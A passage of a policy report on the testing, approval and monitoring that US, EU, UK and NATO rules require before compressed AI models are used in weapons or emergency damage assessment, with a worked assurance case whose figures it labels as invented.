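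## What official rules and safety standards require before use

Official rules determine whether a unit may use its compressed model and who has to accept the test results. The two most important binding texts, the US directive on autonomous weapons and the European Union's AI Act, both require testing before use and can require retesting after a change. But neither mentions pruning or quantization or sets a maximum error rate, so an organisation has to judge for itself when compression has changed a model enough to count as a different one.

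### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole US military. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, but it does not cover unarmed platforms. A classifier on an unarmed surveillance drone therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even if soldiers later fire on the vehicles it identifies.

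Developers must test a covered weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The directive lists decoys among the causes of failure, so a test with only real, undisguised tanks would probably not be enough. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the directive's previous version used the stronger word "ensure". The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

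An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator who tells a drone to look for a particular model of tank has not selected its target. A US weapon that worked like the Swedish strike drone, which chose among several detected objects, would therefore probably be autonomous, even with a pilot standing by. Supervised weapons that use lethal force are exempt from senior approval only in certain defensive roles, such as protecting a base from a mass drone attack.

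If an operator selects every target, the weapon still has to go through testing but needs no senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. These weapons can therefore be exempt from senior approval.

### When compression triggers new testing

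If developers compress a model before the weapon's operational tests, they can test the compressed version, although the directive does not explicitly require the tested and fielded files to be identical. After the initial operational tests, any change must go through "appropriate" verification and testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Pruning, quantization and retraining are all changes, and a classifier that keeps a drone from attacking ambulances is almost certainly a critical safety feature.

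The directive's weak point is the word "appropriate". The directive is most specific about new or revised operating states. Suppose a drone has three states: searching, tracking and attacking. Quantizing its model adds no state, but may make the drone switch from tracking to attacking the wrong vehicle more often. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this, but comparing the quantized model's outputs with the original's on each test item could reveal it.

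A modified weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Ordinary 8-bit quantization would probably not need new approval. Retraining a model to attack a new type of vehicle probably would, because it changes the targets. Heavy pruning is harder to classify. Officials could avoid disputes by setting limits in the first approval, such as how much churn or loss of accuracy on any vehicle type they will accept in a later version.

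The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This encourages frequent retraining, and every retrained version needs testing. A battalion that updates its drones each week would need a steady supply of new labelled images.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing. The annual defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

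### Changes at the Pentagon since 2025

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortens testing. Congress may also add rules. The Senate bill is detailed, the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

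In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that would have to enforce retesting, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to 46 people, about half its previous size. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for testing weapons after changes and decides which new operating states need extra tests. With fewer staff, it may have to rely more on what each programme reports about its own modifications.

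The Pentagon's AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI, is now part of the chief technology officer's organisation. Andrew Mapes, an official in the AI office, argues that the move has let the office work much faster (Federal News Network, *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide*, 2026). But the chief technology officer also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons, so one official is now responsible both for speeding up AI adoption and for much of the testing that could slow it down.

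Staffing is a more immediate problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. These delays affect weapons directly because the directive requires their AI to follow that plan and uses the plan's definition of "robust AI".

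More guidance is available, but little of it is binding. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow, which suits a model that developers keep compressing and retraining. Congress has also ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a classifier used by a single drone unit could go unassessed.

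### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is internal policy, not an Act of Parliament, but the ministry's staff must follow it and can impose it on suppliers through contracts. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and requires testing and assurance throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk.

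NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are political commitments without legal force. The reliability principle commits allies to testing AI for well-defined uses over its entire life cycle. The Pentagon's reliability principle is worded almost identically, and Directive 3000.09 makes it binding for weapons. Taken literally, the life cycle includes a version that a unit compressed the night before a mission. But the principle sets no threshold, so violations are hard to prove.

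### Emergency services under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law for civilian users. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a vehicle classifier that only soldiers use is exempt. If a civil protection agency borrowed the same classifier after a flood, the exemption would not cover that use.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical help, setting priorities for dispatch, and triaging emergency patients. It does not mention damage assessment. A damage map would probably not be high-risk under this heading if a planning office used it, but it probably would be if a fire service used it to decide where to send crews first. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

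From then on, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must test it against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. For emergency dispatch systems, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the results.

A new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to quantize its model can therefore include the quantized version in the first assessment and avoid a second one. If a fire service prunes a supplier's model on its own and the pruning counts as a substantial modification, the fire service legally becomes the provider and takes on all of the provider's duties.

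The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A damage classifier that retrains on its own pseudo-labels creates this risk. The Act does not prohibit such retraining, but it requires measures against the spread of errors.

### Aviation guidance on the final model

Civil aviation has the most explicit guidance on compression. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft. For a pruned and quantized network, the process would be:

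1. Verify the trained model.
2. List every transformation between it and the inference model, including pruning, quantization and conversion to another format.
3. Assess how each transformation affects the model's behaviour and performance.
4. Verify the inference model itself, in the software and on the hardware that will run it.

The fourth step would catch failures such as the missing scale factors that ruined a network's accuracy on a Qualcomm processor. Defence and emergency crews don't have to follow the concept paper, because it is guidance and EU aviation law generally exempts aircraft on military, police, firefighting and search-and-rescue missions. But their agencies could easily copy the four steps into supplier contracts.

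### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case connects such tests to a decision about use. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The argument starts with one main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to set the order of inspections", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. British defence has long required safety cases of this kind for its equipment.

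AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. No law in the fields discussed here requires it. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Describe the system, its surroundings and the model's role in it.
2. **Requirements.** Turn the system's safety needs into measurable limits for the model.
3. **Data.** Collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and justify the choice.
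4. **Learning.** Train the model and test it internally.
5. **Verification.** Test it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Install the model, test the whole system and plan for the model's errors.

Compression belongs in the fourth stage, so that verification in the fifth covers the compressed model. If engineers verify the original and compress it just before installation, they have to verify it again, because the evidence from the fifth stage applies only to the original.

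### A worked case for a damage-assessment model

Suppose a fire service in an EU country wants to use a pruned, 8-bit model to classify damage after windstorms. The figures below are invented to illustrate the argument.

The main claim is that the model marks no more than 10% of visibly damaged buildings as "no visible damage". The fire service may use the results only to decide which buildings its crews check first. Crews still visit the buildings marked "no visible damage" later, and nobody may use the results to refuse aid or assume that a building is empty. The approval covers windstorms, daylight, flat terrain and two named cameras. It excludes roads because CLARKE's road results were poor in the drone exercise.

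The developers freeze the compressed file, record its checksum and run all the final tests on the device that crews will carry. The test set contains 2,000 buildings from storms whose data they did not use in development. Two people label each building separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles any disagreements.

The developers must not use the test images for pruning, quantization or self-labelling, even with the labels removed. Otherwise, the test would no longer measure how the model performs on new buildings. The labellers therefore withhold both the images and the labels from the developers, and check for near-identical photographs from the same flights.

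They also accept only one version for the test, which the developers choose on other data, because the best score of 20 versions would be partly luck. The final version's results are:

| Buildings in the test | Marked "damaged" | Marked "no visible damage" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 damaged | 300 | 24 | 76 |
| 1,600 undamaged | 96 | 1,184 | 320 |

The model wrongly cleared 24 of the 400 damaged buildings, or 6%. If the errors are independent, the true rate is below 9% with 95% confidence, which meets the limit. But storm damage comes in clusters, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the fire service should also check the results for each storm.

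The original model wrongly cleared 16 of the same buildings. Compression corrected six of these errors and introduced 14 new ones, a net increase of 2 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points, within the 5-point equivalence margin that the fire service set before the test.

The model gives no answer when its confidence is below 80%, a threshold that the developers chose on separate labelled images. A person then looks at the photograph, and if nobody is free, a crew treats the building as possibly damaged. In a town of 10,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are damaged, the same error rates would give:

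- 1,290 buildings marked "damaged", of which 750 really are
- 1,990 buildings without an answer, which take one person about five and a half hours to check at ten seconds each
- 6,720 cleared buildings, of which 60 are damaged

Checking all 10,000 photographs by hand would take almost 28 hours. The model saves a lot of time, but it delays visits to about 60 damaged buildings.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

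Each day, someone checks 100 cleared buildings chosen at random. If the model works as it did in the test, about one of them will be damaged. The fire service stops using the model if the check finds four or more damaged buildings, which would happen by chance on about 1% of days. If 8% of the cleared buildings were damaged, the check would find at least four about 96% of the time. But if the number of wrongly cleared buildings doubled, it would find that many on about one day in ten, so the fire service should also add up the results over several days.

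Some grounds for withdrawing the model require no labelled data. The fire service suspends the model if it leaves more than 35% of buildings without an answer, compared with 20% in the test, or if the installed file no longer matches its checksum. A new camera, a software update, further compression or any retraining also ends the approval until the new version has passed its own tests. An earthquake ends the approval too, because the tests covered only windstorms. The fire service keeps a manual procedure ready, since a crew with no alternative will be reluctant to switch the model off.

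The parts of the case come from different places:

| Part of the case | From a rule or standard | From the research |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and limits | AI Act, which requires a stated purpose and known limits | CLARKE's errors on roads and in mountains |
| Error limit chosen before the test | AI Act | The equivalence margin for comparison with the original |
| Tests of the final version on the device | EASA guidance, not binding here | Changed answers after conversion |
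| Independently labelled test set | AI Act and AMLAS | The ban on using its images for self-labelling |
| No answer below 80% confidence | AI Act requires human oversight, but no such threshold | Tests of confidence after compression |
| Daily random checks | AI Act requires monitoring, but not this method | Confident errors that a check of doubtful answers would miss |
| Withdrawal | AI Act requires users to suspend a system that presents a risk | The exact triggers |

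A vehicle-recognition model on a US weapon would need a similar case, but the rule for abstaining would have a firmer legal basis. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. It does not set a minimum confidence level, so that number would again have to come from tests of the compressed model.

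### Speed and safety in an emergency

The strongest objection to these requirements is that people may die during testing. Attack drones can change before a long approval process finishes, and the first days after a disaster matter most for people trapped under rubble. A tool with an uncertain error rate may therefore be better than no tool.

The Pentagon currently takes this position too. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance,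 which Hegseth reissued in corrected form in November, is meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons.

A fire service can do most of the testing before a storm. On the day, it then only has to check that the model still works in the new place. At one minute per building, five people can label a random sample of 300 in an hour. The fire service can then use the model to decide the order of inspections, knowing its measured error rate, while testing it for other uses.

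Under the AI Act, a civil protection authority facing an imminent threat to life can start using a high-risk system before it is authorised and request authorisation during or after its use. The regulator can grant authorisation only if the system meets the Act's technical requirements. Like the American waiver, this exception lets use begin before approval but does not make an untested model acceptable.

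Limited use can easily expand, however. An emergency manager who receives a map with thousands of buildings marked clear may treat it as proof that they are safe. Practitioners who trained on CLARKE showed little interest in its performance, so few users are likely to look up an error rate in the instructions. The fire service should print on the map itself that about 60 of the buildings marked clear are probably damaged.

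Rushing a model into use is harder to justify for weapons that select their own targets, because a strike cannot be undone, whereas a crew can later visit a house that a model misclassified. Gallego warns that rushed systems could kill friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary could provoke such an incident to make a host country close its bases to US forces. A unit that urgently needs a compressed model could use it to point out possible targets while an operator selects each one. The software should then lock operators out of the autonomous mode, because operators under fire may disobey an order not to use it.
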